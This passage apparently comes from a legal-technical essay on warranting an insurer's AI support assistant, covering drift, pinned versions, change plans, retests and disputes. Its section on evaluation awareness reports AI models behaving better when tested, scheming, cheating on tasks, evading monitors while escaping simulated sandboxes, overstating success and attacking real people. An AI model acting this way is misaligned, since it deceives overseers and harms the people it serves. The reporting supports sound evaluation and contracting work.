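The best-known study of changing systems is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. In its first version, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that the model had become much worse, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was doing much arithmetic. When Chen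 and his co-authors added composite numbers to the test, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

The behaviour had changed, but a test with only one correct answer could not show whether the model had lost an ability or changed a habit. A retest containing only emergencies would have the same flaw, since an assistant that told every caller to ring for an ambulance would pass it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors add that the study compared openly different versions. It therefore showed that an update can change behaviour sharply, which is a good argument for pinning, but it did not show a provider changing a pinned model.

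Changes in the callers are harder to assign to either party. Suppose that at signature 5% of conversations concern disputed claims, and the assistant gives harmful answers in 3% of those and 0.2% of the rest. In June the insurer tightens its rules for approving treatment, and disputes rise to 20% of conversations. In the same month the seller moves to a new model, which fails in 6% of disputes and 0.3% of the rest. The overall failure rates would be:

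| | 5% of conversations are disputes | 20% of conversations are disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.34% | 0.76% |
| New model | 0.59% | 1.44% |

The June rate of 1.44% is above the limit. The seller can fairly reply that its new model would have met the limit with the original mix of callers, and the insurer that the old model would have met it with the new mix. The breach required both changes, so no calculation will settle who caused it. The contract has to allocate that risk beforehand, and the parties need to record failure rates by group from the start or they won't be able to fill in the table.

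Attackers can raise the failure rate even when the system and the honest callers stay the same. A method published in May may still work in December, and a pinned model gives attackers a fixed target. The insurer's attack test also gets harder over time, because it allows published methods and their number grows, so a seller that passed in January could fail in October with an identical assistant. Freezing the list of methods at signature would be unfair to the insurer, whose real attackers will use the new ones. A fairer test would use every method published at least 30 days earlier, which gives the seller a month to respond.

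### Available but unsafe

Contracts for hosted software already track performance over time with service levels. Each specifies an indicator to measure, a target, a measuring window and a list of exclusions. Sellers are used to promising availability in this form. According to *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, sellers still typically promise only availability in contracts for AI agents.

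The measurement period and the exclusions can matter as much as the target. The toolkit's 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime when measured over a month, 130 over a 90-day quarter and 526 over a year. A two-hour outage would therefore miss the monthly target but meet a quarterly one. The toolkit's formula also excludes any maintenance that the seller announces seven days ahead, with no cap on the hours. An assistant that was offline for ten hours of announced maintenance every month could still be recorded as 100% available.

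*The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, a post by another law firm, Shumaker, notes that an AI system can be "up" while its outputs are unreliable or its actions unsafe. For example, with the earlier figures for blocked answers, a month-long crash of the insurer's filter would raise the rate of harmful conversations from 0.8% to 1.5% while availability stayed at 100%.

The parties could add a service level for the filter. The indicator would be the share of answers that pass through the filter before a policyholder sees them, which the seller can count automatically from its logs. With 60,000 answers a month, a target of 99.99% would allow 6 unscreened answers. There should be no exclusion for maintenance, because the assistant can stop answering and show the emergency number instead. But that pause must not count against the availability target, or the seller would have a reason to run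 the assistant without its filter.

This service level warns the insurer within hours, whereas the monthly sample takes weeks. It cannot replace the sample, because a filter can screen every answer and still pass bad ones.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical software have a similar problem, because the FDA authorises one version of a device and the maker wants to keep improving it. In 2022 Congress addressed this by passing a law that allows predetermined change control plans. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

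The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe each intended modification, explain how the maker will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. The maker commits to acceptance criteria before it knows how the new version will score. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

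In a private version, the insurer would take the FDA's place, though it has less expertise and no power to inspect. *Silent Updates* proposes three triggers that would help. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. Measurable drift in a model whose name hasn't changed would require updated documents. A change to any component, such as a filter, would require disclosure within a fixed time. The component trigger depends on the provider's honesty, but the drift trigger can catch unreported changes. The paper offers its numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warns that providers may tune their systems to a known set of tests.

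For the insurer's assistant, the plan might look like this.

| Change | Notice | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a policy document | Same-day log entry | None |
| Rewording instructions, or adjusting the filter or settings | 10 days | Old and new versions answer the same 300 difficult conversations, and people review every difference |
| New model, host, filter or tool | 30 days | 2,000 new conversations, with no more than 12 failures |
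| New use, such as letting the assistant decide claims | Outside the plan | A new agreement |

A new model can fail at most 12 of 2,000 trials and still support a 1% limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 1% would pass about 4% of the time. The small test for reworded instructions is weaker, so the seller could also give a new instruction to 5% of callers for a week before everyone gets it. Anthropic similarly now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

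### Who should bear the cost of drift

Sellers are getting advice to refuse this risk. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), written for technology chief executives, recommends contracts that treat behavioural drift as a natural characteristic of AI systems, not a breach of warranty or service level. It also recommends that customers check high-risk outputs themselves and sellers set separate caps on losses from drift.

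There is a reasonable case for some of this. The insurer's seller did not train the model, cannot stop its developer from retiring it, and may recover almost nothing from the developer if the model gets worse. The seller also does not choose what policyholders ask. If it had to bear the risk of every change, it would charge for that risk or decline to give a warranty.

But Gartner defines behavioural drift as real-world outputs diverging from the behaviour that was "originally tested, validated and expected". A failure rate that rises from 0.3% to 3% fits that definition. If the insurer accepted such a clause alongside the seller's promise of no more than 1 failure in 100, the clause would excuse nearly every breach the promise was meant to cover.

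Shumaker takes the opposite view, that contracts should measure drift and define a decline in performance as an event that triggers duties and remedies. Otherwise the customer has to detect changes it cannot see. Faegre Drinker compares AI agents to outsourcing, in which the contractor is responsible for its staff's performance. These are all commercial advisers, and none gives figures on what contracts provide in practice.

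The buyers' side has the better argument about changes to the system. The seller, unlike the insurer, picked the model and the host, can test a replacement before using it, and can build the cost into its price. Gartner itself tells sellers to monitor outputs continuously, and a seller that does so will have the evidence it needs to manage the risk. The buyers' argument is weaker on changes in the callers, particularly those the insurer causes, such as the tightened approval rules. The word "drift" covers both kinds of change, but the parties can fairly easily separate them in the contract.

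### Version and change clauses for the insurer

The clauses could read as follows, with invented figures and the change plan attached.

1. The pinned version is the configuration in the attached list, which gives the model's dated version and host, the full instructions, the filter and its threshold, the tools, the search software and every setting. The seller will keep a copy of each part it controls.
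2. The seller will not change the pinned version for 12 months from the first day of service, except under the change plan or paragraph 4. If the developer or host announces an earlier retirement, the seller will tell the insurer within five working days.
3. A new version that passes the plan's test becomes the pinned version. If it fails, the seller will keep the old one, or send conversations to staff if the old one is no longer available.
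4. The seller may change the instructions or filter immediately to stop a specific and identified harm. It will tell the insurer within 24 hours what it changed and why, and test the change within 14 days. A change that fails the test, or that the seller has not tested by then, must be withdrawn.
5. The promised failure rate applies during and after every change, including changes by the model's developer or host. Behavioural drift is not a defence.
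6. The promise applies to the conversations that policyholders actually have. If the share of disputed claims or emergencies is more than double its share at signature for two months in a row, either party may request a new test and a review of the price and limit. If the insurer's own change of rules caused the increase, the seller is not in breach for any month in which its failure rates, weighted by the original shares, meet the limit.
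7. The attack test may use any method published at least 30 days earlier.
8. At least 99.99% of answers each month will pass through the filter before a policyholder sees them. If the filter fails, the assistant will stop and show the emergency number, and that time does not count as downtime.
9. The seller will check the hosted model for changes every day and report an alarm within one working day. An alarm is not a breach, but the insurer may then require the plan's test for a new model.

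Under paragraph 6, the insurer would bear the June breach, because it tightened its own rules and the new model's rate of harmful answers with the original mix of callers was 0.59%. If a flu epidemic had pushed up the rate instead, the seller would have borne the breach until the parties agreed on new terms.

The timetable is tightest when the developer retires a model. If the developer gives three months' notice on September 1, the seller must choose a new model, run 2,000 test conversations and give the insurer 30 days' warning before December 1. The seller has until about the end of October to find a model that passes. If none does, the insurer's staff will be answering the chats in December, so the insurer should ask for the seller's list of candidate models well before any retirement notice.

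## Models that behave differently when they are tested

The insurer accepted the 1% limit partly because the seller found 3 failures in 1,000 test conversations, and the change plan allows a new model into service after 2,000 more test conversations. These tests support a promise about policyholders only if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real conversations. Even if the test questions match those of real policyholders, a model may detect signs of testing, such as an oddly tidy script, and answer differently. A larger test won't solve this problem if every added conversation has the same signs.

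### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap for one behaviour at a time. Testers give a model the same tasks in two kinds of context, one with the usual marks of a test and one that resembles ordinary use. If P_T is the behaviour's rate in the test-like context and P_D its rate in the ordinary one, the Evaluation Differential is:

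ED = P_T − P_D

For a harmful behaviour, a negative differential means that the model behaves worse in use than under test. The same judge must score both sets of outputs, as in a rerun. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue only that signs of testing have become inputs that can change what a model does, not that models are aware in any philosophical sense.

They also prove that testers cannot work out the difference from an average score. Suppose a score weights test-like and ordinary contexts equally. One model shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. Both score 50%, but their differentials are 100 percentage points and zero. An assistant that never fails in test-like conversations and fails in 2% of ordinary ones has the same 1% average as an assistant that fails in 1% of both. Testers can tell these two assistants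 apart only by counting failures separately for each kind of conversation. If all of the seller's 1,000 conversations looked like tests, the seller has no ordinary ones to count.

In the paper's invented example, an evaluation finds that a model schemes, or covertly works against the people it serves, in 5% of cases. The promised ceiling in use is 10%. Other evidence suggests that the model schemes less under test, with a rate 20 points lower than in use (a differential of −20 points). The rate in use would then be 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the ceiling. Any differential below −5 points would also put the rate above 10%. The seller's assistant has a smaller margin. Its failure rate in the test was 0.3% and the limit is 1%, so it exceeds the limit if its failure rate with real policyholders is more than 0.7 points higher than in the test.

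The conclusion of the example depends entirely on the −20, which nobody can establish without some evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The formula is more useful for working out beforehand how large the difference can be before a promise becomes false.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four classes according to what still holds once there is evidence that a model behaves differently when it is tested. The examples here are the insurer's.

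| Class | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The assistant can direct a caller with chest pain to an ambulance | The claim that it did so under the test's conditions |
| Degraded | The assistant gives harmful answers in 0.3% of conversations | The test result, and a one-sided limit on the rate in use if the direction of the difference is known |
| Inverted | The rate in use is no more than 1%, but evidence puts it over 0.7 points above the test rate | Only a claim about test conditions |
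| Undetermined | The assistant resists attackers in use as well as it does in the attack test, and nobody can measure the difference | A weakened claim, with a note of what evidence would settle it |

A stable claim can also be a limit, if the test is known to be harsher than ordinary use. The contract should state the gap in percentage points. The paper also offers a standardised differential, which divides the gap by the typical spread of the scores, but this would mislead the insurer. A rise from 0.3% under test to 1.3% in use would more than quadruple the rate of harm and break the promise, yet the standardised figure would be only about −0.11, and statisticians conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect.

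### Signs that models recognise tests

Researchers can find signs that a model has recognised a test even when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal numbers into readable text. One copy of the model writes an explanation of the numbers, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the explanation alone. The explanations showed signs of test recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said during that test that it suspected it was being tested. It was under 1% in real conversations with users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

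Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes invent details. The figures also don't show that Claude behaved differently on the problems where the signs appeared. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that nobody measured its behaviour on matching tasks in ordinary use, so they class the coding score as undetermined and a claim about destructive actions as only a candidate for inversion.

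Models can easily recognise ordinary tests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Even when it wasn't asked whether it was being tested, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

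Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) provides the most direct example of a changed result, though from a test of ability rather than safety. It reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. A high score on those questions is weak evidence of research skill and no evidence of whether the model gives harmful advice.

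By late 2026 developers were reporting more test recognition in newer models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that internal signs of test recognition seemed to affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely estimates how those choices changed, or in which direction. A buyer cannot adjust a failure rate without knowing both. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September to state that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test recognition.

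In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that models are also becoming harder to monitor in use, because several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

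The researchers gave a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, the task of escaping. It refused to try in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This shows that the model can evade a monitor, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so unasked. The institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, which bears more directly on a warranty.

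### Better or worse under test

Some experiments suggest that recognising a test makes models behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, admittedly tentative test in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a planted chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's 27-point drop is not a full Evaluation Differential, because both versions of the task were tests.

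*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw a similar lesson from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation. Training against scheming lowered the rate of covert actions, but the rate rose again when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, so part of the apparent improvement depended on the model recognising the test.

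*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. In contrast to the evidence above, all six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. A seller that asks its assistant only whether it suspects a test could therefore miss the effect of what the assistant believes the test is for.

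*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave badly because it believes it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But the model also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed, so a mistaken belief cannot fully explain what it did.

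None of these experiments measured a support assistant's advice to policyholders. They show that a model's behavior can change a lot when it is tested, and that the direction of the change depends on the model and the task, so the insurer cannot correct the seller's 0.3% by adding a standard allowance.

Volkswagen's diesel cars presented a simpler version of this problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where nitrogen oxide emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed. Volkswagen designed that behaviour, so investigators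 could look for the code and the people who approved it. A model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending or knowing about it. If the seller promised only that it had not designed the assistant to recognise tests, it could keep that promise even if the assistant behaved quite differently with policyholders. The insurer's clause should therefore depend on the difference in behaviour, regardless of intent.

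### Auditing the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. The auditor starts by writing the claim in measurable form and setting any limit in advance. The auditor then prepares two versions of the same tasks, one test-like and one ordinary. People who don't know which is which try to sort them, and the auditor lists the features that distinguish the two. Next, the auditor looks for signs that the model recognises the test, runs both versions on the same model and removes the suspicious features one at a time to see which change the behaviour. The audit ends with a restricted claim, printed beside the original with the reason for the change.

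An outsider with ordinary access to the model can do most of this. Only the internal signs normally require the developer's help, which is why the audit gives priority to behaviour. But Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published incidents, so its cost and reliability in a commercial dispute are unknown.

They worry most about who defines ordinary use, because a developer that writes both versions could choose an ordinary version that suits it. The insurer is unusually well placed to define ordinary use, since it will hold thousands of its policyholders' conversations.

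### Drafting for a difference

The seller will reasonably want to limit its promise about the test result to the conditions it observed. The insurer can accept this limit as long as it doesn't also apply to the promised monthly rate. The parties measure that rate on real conversations, so it will include any harm the test missed. The danger is greater for promises that only a test can check, and for decisions the parties make before the monthly counts begin.

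Real conversations can improve those tests too. Williams and colleagues tested the method behind OpenAI's published estimates for GPT-5.5, in which a new model replays a random sample of past conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the later rates. If a seller's forecast of 0.3% was five times too low, the true rate would be 1.5%. A replay is therefore a useful check before launch, but it can't replace the monthly count.

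The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real systems. The insurer's assistant looks up policies and claims, so replaying a conversation requires those records as they stood that day. OpenAI's sample also left out conversations with attached files, which the insurer should include because policyholders upload documents.

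Removing names may not protect a policyholder with a rare illness in a small town. The insurer can reduce the risk by running replays on its own systems, giving the seller only counts and deleting the copies. Before launch, it could ask volunteers to share their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public collection of volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024, and its forecasts were within about a factor of three on average. The forecasts were far worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, and such a collection would contain few questions about insurance claims. Outsiders can also study real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe cases of overstated success, and about another 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring.

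For written tests, the parties should vary how much each prompt looks like a test. The same question about chest pain could appear once as a tidy numbered script and once with spelling mistakes, halfway through a complaint about a bill. The parties will still miss small differences. With 1,000 conversations in each form, they would detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.3% only about three times in four.

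Disclosure is less of a burden on the seller, but the clause has to specify what the seller must disclose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they state which kind of test awareness was measured. Internal signs of test awareness would be a poor trigger for a duty to disclose on their own, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts. A seller should report these signs, but the insurer most needs the failure rates with and without signs of testing.

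Sometimes nobody will be able to measure the difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. The seller should normally bear this risk because it chose the model, unless the insurer has withheld the conversations that would have allowed a measurement.

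With invented figures, the insurer's terms might be:

1. The seller warrants its March result only for the conditions of that test. The monthly limit applies to policyholders' real conversations, whatever the assistant did under test.
2. The 2,000 conversations in the change plan's test for a new model will resemble ordinary chats. The seller will also run 1,000 of the same tasks with plain signs of testing. Reviewers will not know which are which, and the parties will not combine the two counts.
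3. Before each change of model, the insurer will replay 2,000 real conversations on its own systems, with identifying details removed. The seller will receive only the counts, and the insurer will delete the copies within 30 days.
4. The seller will disclose any evidence it has, including the developer's published findings, that the assistant or its model behaves differently under test. It will give both failure rates where they exist, and otherwise state that nobody has measured the effect.
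5. If the parties cannot measure the difference for a new model, it will serve only 5% of callers for the first four weeks, and staff will read every conversation. The monthly limit still applies. If the measurement failed because the insurer withheld its conversations, the limit will not apply to the new model during those four weeks.

Suppose a new model fails in 3 of the 1,000 conversations that show signs of testing and in 22 of the 2,000 that look ordinary. The rates are 0.3% and 1.1%, a differential of −0.8 percentage points. The 22 failures exceed the change plan's limit of 12, so the model stays out of service. If the seller had combined the counts, it could have reported 25 failures in 3,000 conversations, or 0.83%, and the model would have appeared to meet the insurer's limit.

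## Retesting the claim and settling a dispute

The insurer and the seller have now agreed on most of the warranty's terms. Their schedule, with the retest terms added, is below.

| Item | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Covered use | Conversations in English or Spanish that policyholders start on the insurer's website or app, on any subject, up to 30 answers |
| Pinned version | The attached configuration, for 12 months from the first day of service |
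| Failure | A conversation with at least one message at level 2 or 3 |
| Judge | The named model version and marking guide, with two reviewers for every flag and a third if they disagree |
| Test result | 3 failures in 1,000 conversations in March |
| Promised rate | No more than 1 in 100 conversations in any calendar month |
| Breach number | 16 in 1,000, then 32 in 2,000 |
| Emergencies and Spanish | The same limit for each, counted quarterly (11 in 600) |
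| Attack test | Success in no more than 2 of 40 scenarios, with 20 hours and 500 messages |
| Policyholders' records | A technical lock, with one failure proving a breach |
| Filter | At least 99.99% of answers screened each month |
| New model | 30 days' notice and no more than 12 failures in 2,000 new conversations |
| Signs of testing | Another 1,000 conversations with plain signs of testing, counted separately |
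| Drift | No defence, except where the insurer's own change of rules caused the increase |
| Retest | A fresh sample from the same month, on a stated ground |
| Disputed facts | A neutral expert, whose findings bind both parties |
| Remedy | In a separate clause |

### A dispute about October

Suppose the October count is 7 failures in 1,000 conversations, but the insurer's complaints team knows of 25 harmful conversations that month. The complaints don't prove a breach, because 25 out of 10,000 conversations is only 0.25%. But ten of the 25 are missing from the list the parties sampled from. The seller's software had dropped them after staff took over the conversations, although they still count under the scope clause.

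Under the rate clause, neither party can ask for another sample just because it dislikes the result, so the contract has to list the grounds for a retest. Sensible grounds are an incomplete list of conversations, a configuration other than the pinned one, the wrong judge or marking guide, and missing records. Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark* advises the parties to settle who may start a test, who pays and who may challenge the result. It warns that unlimited testing on request can become a tactic for constant renegotiation. Here the insurer sends a notice naming the month, the promise and the ground, which also protects its legal remedy. The seller pays for the retest because its software caused the error.

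Both parties then stop deleting October's records. They will need the conversations, the filter's decisions, each day's version of the policy documents, the configuration, and every mark from the judge and reviewers. The seller holds most of this, so the contract should require it to send the insurer a hash of the log at the end of each month. If anyone later altered the log, the hash would no longer match. The insurer can't use a hash to detect conversations that the software never logged, so it should also keep its own count of the chats policyholders start.

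In American sales law, Section 2-515 of the Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *Preserving Evidence of Goods in Dispute*) lets either party inspect, test and sample disputed goods, even if the other party holds them. It also lets the parties agree to be bound by a third party's findings. A court may decide that a hosted assistant doesn't count as goods, so the insurer should write both rights into the contract.

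The parties can count October's failures from the existing conversations without running the assistant again, but they need access to the pinned version to find the cause. Suppose the seller argues that the assistant failed because the insurer had uploaded a document with the wrong claim deadline. A neutral expert could replay each failed conversation ten times with that document and ten times with the deadline corrected. If most of the failures disappeared with the corrected deadline, the seller would have a good argument. The expert should do this before the model's developer retires it.

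For the new count, the parties agree on a complete list of October's conversations before the expert draws 1,000 at random, so that neither party can dispute a conversation's eligibility after seeing that it is in the sample. The agreed judge reads the sample with the usual 100 known failures mixed in. New reviewers then check the flagged conversations without seeing the earlier marks or knowing who asked for the retest.

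If the corrected count is 9, there is no breach. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, but the insurer has the burden of proof.

A corrected count of 13 isn't a breach either, although the measured rate is 1.3%, because an assistant that failed in exactly 1% of conversations would produce 13 or more failures about one time in five. The insurer should still check that the count has been corrected. If reviewers upheld 13 failures but they and the judge caught only 80 of the 100 known failures, the corrected count is 16.25 and the parties must draw a second sample.

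With a corrected count of 18, they draw another 1,000 conversations from October. The seller is in breach if the second sample has 14 or more failures, bringing the total to at least 32. The second sample would have that many failures about 13% of the time if the true failure rate were exactly 1%, and about 94% of the time if it were 2%.

Suppose the total is 33 and the seller disputes four marks. If the expert overturns two of them, the total falls to 31 and the seller wins. The expert should therefore decide the disputed marks without knowing the total. The expert settles facts, such as whether the list was complete and which answers were harmful, and an arbitrator or court decides what the contract means and what the seller owes.

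A seller may worry about showing its instructions and filter to a customer. JAMS, an American arbitration provider, has rules for AI disputes. JD Supra's *JAMS unveils new arbitration rules for artificial intelligence disputes* explains that, by default, only experts whom the parties agree on or the arbitrator designates can see the AI system and its training data. According to an article in the Daily Journal, JAMS also proposes arbitrators who know about AI, and limits expert evidence to written reports and directed oral answers. The rules took effect in April 2024 and apply only if the parties have agreed to use them, which they can do by including JAMS's model clause in their contract.

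### When the seller's data decide

The model contract by Bridge and colleagues would work much less well for the October dispute. The provider measures its own performance and reports it monthly. The customer gets "reasonable access" to the underlying data, but the parties must resolve any dispute using the same data and the unwritten Schedule A-1. The insurer could notice the ten missing conversations by checking the seller's list, but the clause doesn't mention the insurer's own records or a neutral expert.

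The audit clause doesn't fill the gap. In their notes, Bridge and colleagues call audit rights the primary means of enforcing "the security and other obligations" in the agreement, but the clause covers only compliance with section 11, on security. This weakness is surprising in a contract written for buyers, but the insurer can easily fix it by extending the audit right to the performance promises and replacing the provider's data with an expert's findings from both parties' records.

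MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, handles its own evidence better. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) recommend preserving test configurations, timestamps, system identifiers, outputs and scoring records for authorised reviewers, partly to resolve disputes. They think verification should rest on this evidence and independent review, not on a developer's word alone.

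### Why reruns disagree

The October retest uses recorded conversations. Rerunning the seller's March test is harder because the insurer has to reproduce both the test and the assistant.

In 2023, users of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Both scores came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run the test. The original program checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. Stanford's program required the model to produce the right letter as its next word. The program from the research group EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the full written answers.

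The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% on MMLU with the original program, 63.7% with Stanford's and 48.8% with EleutherAI's. Falcon-40B, a rival model, was about 8 points behind LLaMA with the original program but about 4 points ahead with EleutherAI's. Until EleutherAI's program was updated to match the original, a warranty that the LLaMA model scores "at least 60% on MMLU" would have been true under two programs and false under the third.

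The insurer could have the same trouble with a much simpler setting, the limit on answer length. If its test program cut answers off after 200 words and the seller's did not, the advice to call an ambulance might be in the part that was cut.

Safety scores can vary even more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave 13 open models the prompts from five safety benchmarks, then ran each benchmark's scorer on all the answers. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked only about 12% of the same answers that way. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as a failure, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details.

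Changing the scorer usually moved the results more than changing the prompts, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive because their sample is small. The three models whose rankings moved most had all been fine-tuned for finance or medicine, which gives buyers of specialised assistants reason for caution. One finance model's rank spanned nine positions out of 13. The benchmarks also ranked models fairly consistently on fraud but not on privacy, so a general promise about "privacy failures" would need an especially careful definition.

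Often the buyer can't reproduce the test conditions because nobody has published them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a study that tried 6.5 million prompt variations on 20 models. Rankings often reversed when prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, yet most papers report results from a single prompt and leave out the template or settings.

Models may also be withdrawn before anyone can retest them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight hosted models to outline the structure of the same prompts several times. Within ten weeks, four of the eight had been withdrawn, so nobody can now run the study as he specified it. Another model had returned no results. Sarkar suspects that his software timed out too soon, but he can't check because that model is no longer available either. If the seller and the insurer waited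 three months to investigate a failure, they could likewise be unable to determine its cause.

Sarkar's analysis also depended on choices he had not at first documented. He had measured some prompts more than once, and two equally reasonable rules for combining the measurements gave headline results 7 percentage points apart. The insurer's contract should therefore include the program that calculates the count and the conversations and marks it uses.

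The models used to judge answers can also be retired. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project on testing mental health chatbots, replaced the retired judge models in one benchmark with newer ones. The scores shifted substantially on nearly every measure, although the chatbots' answers were identical. Another benchmark's results stayed largely stable when models changed, so such shifts don't always happen.

A rerun can also repeat the first test's mistake if it uses the same faulty grader. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found automatic graders that gave repeatable marks and passed checks of overall agreement, but under-reported successful attacks more than twentyfold. The known failures in the insurer's monthly sample should expose such a grader if some of them resemble the attacks it misses.

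Leaked test items have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as rejecting correct answers. These problems were unusually difficult, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and called for more privately written tests. If the seller's 1,000 conversations leaked into a model's training data, a rerun might show 3 failures again even though real policyholders fared much worse.

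### A reproducibility standard for safety claims

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require better evidence for claims that a frontier model is safe enough. They think the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They cite a 2025 index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency and none adequately disclosed how much its test data overlapped with its training data. So a buyer can't rely on published documents to learn whether a test has leaked into a model's training data.

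Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim and state which system they tested, in what environment and with which components, and how uncertain the result was. They would publish the evidence if that was safe, and otherwise independent reviewers would examine it in confidence. If nobody outside could see the evidence for a claim, authors could still include the claim as background, but could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

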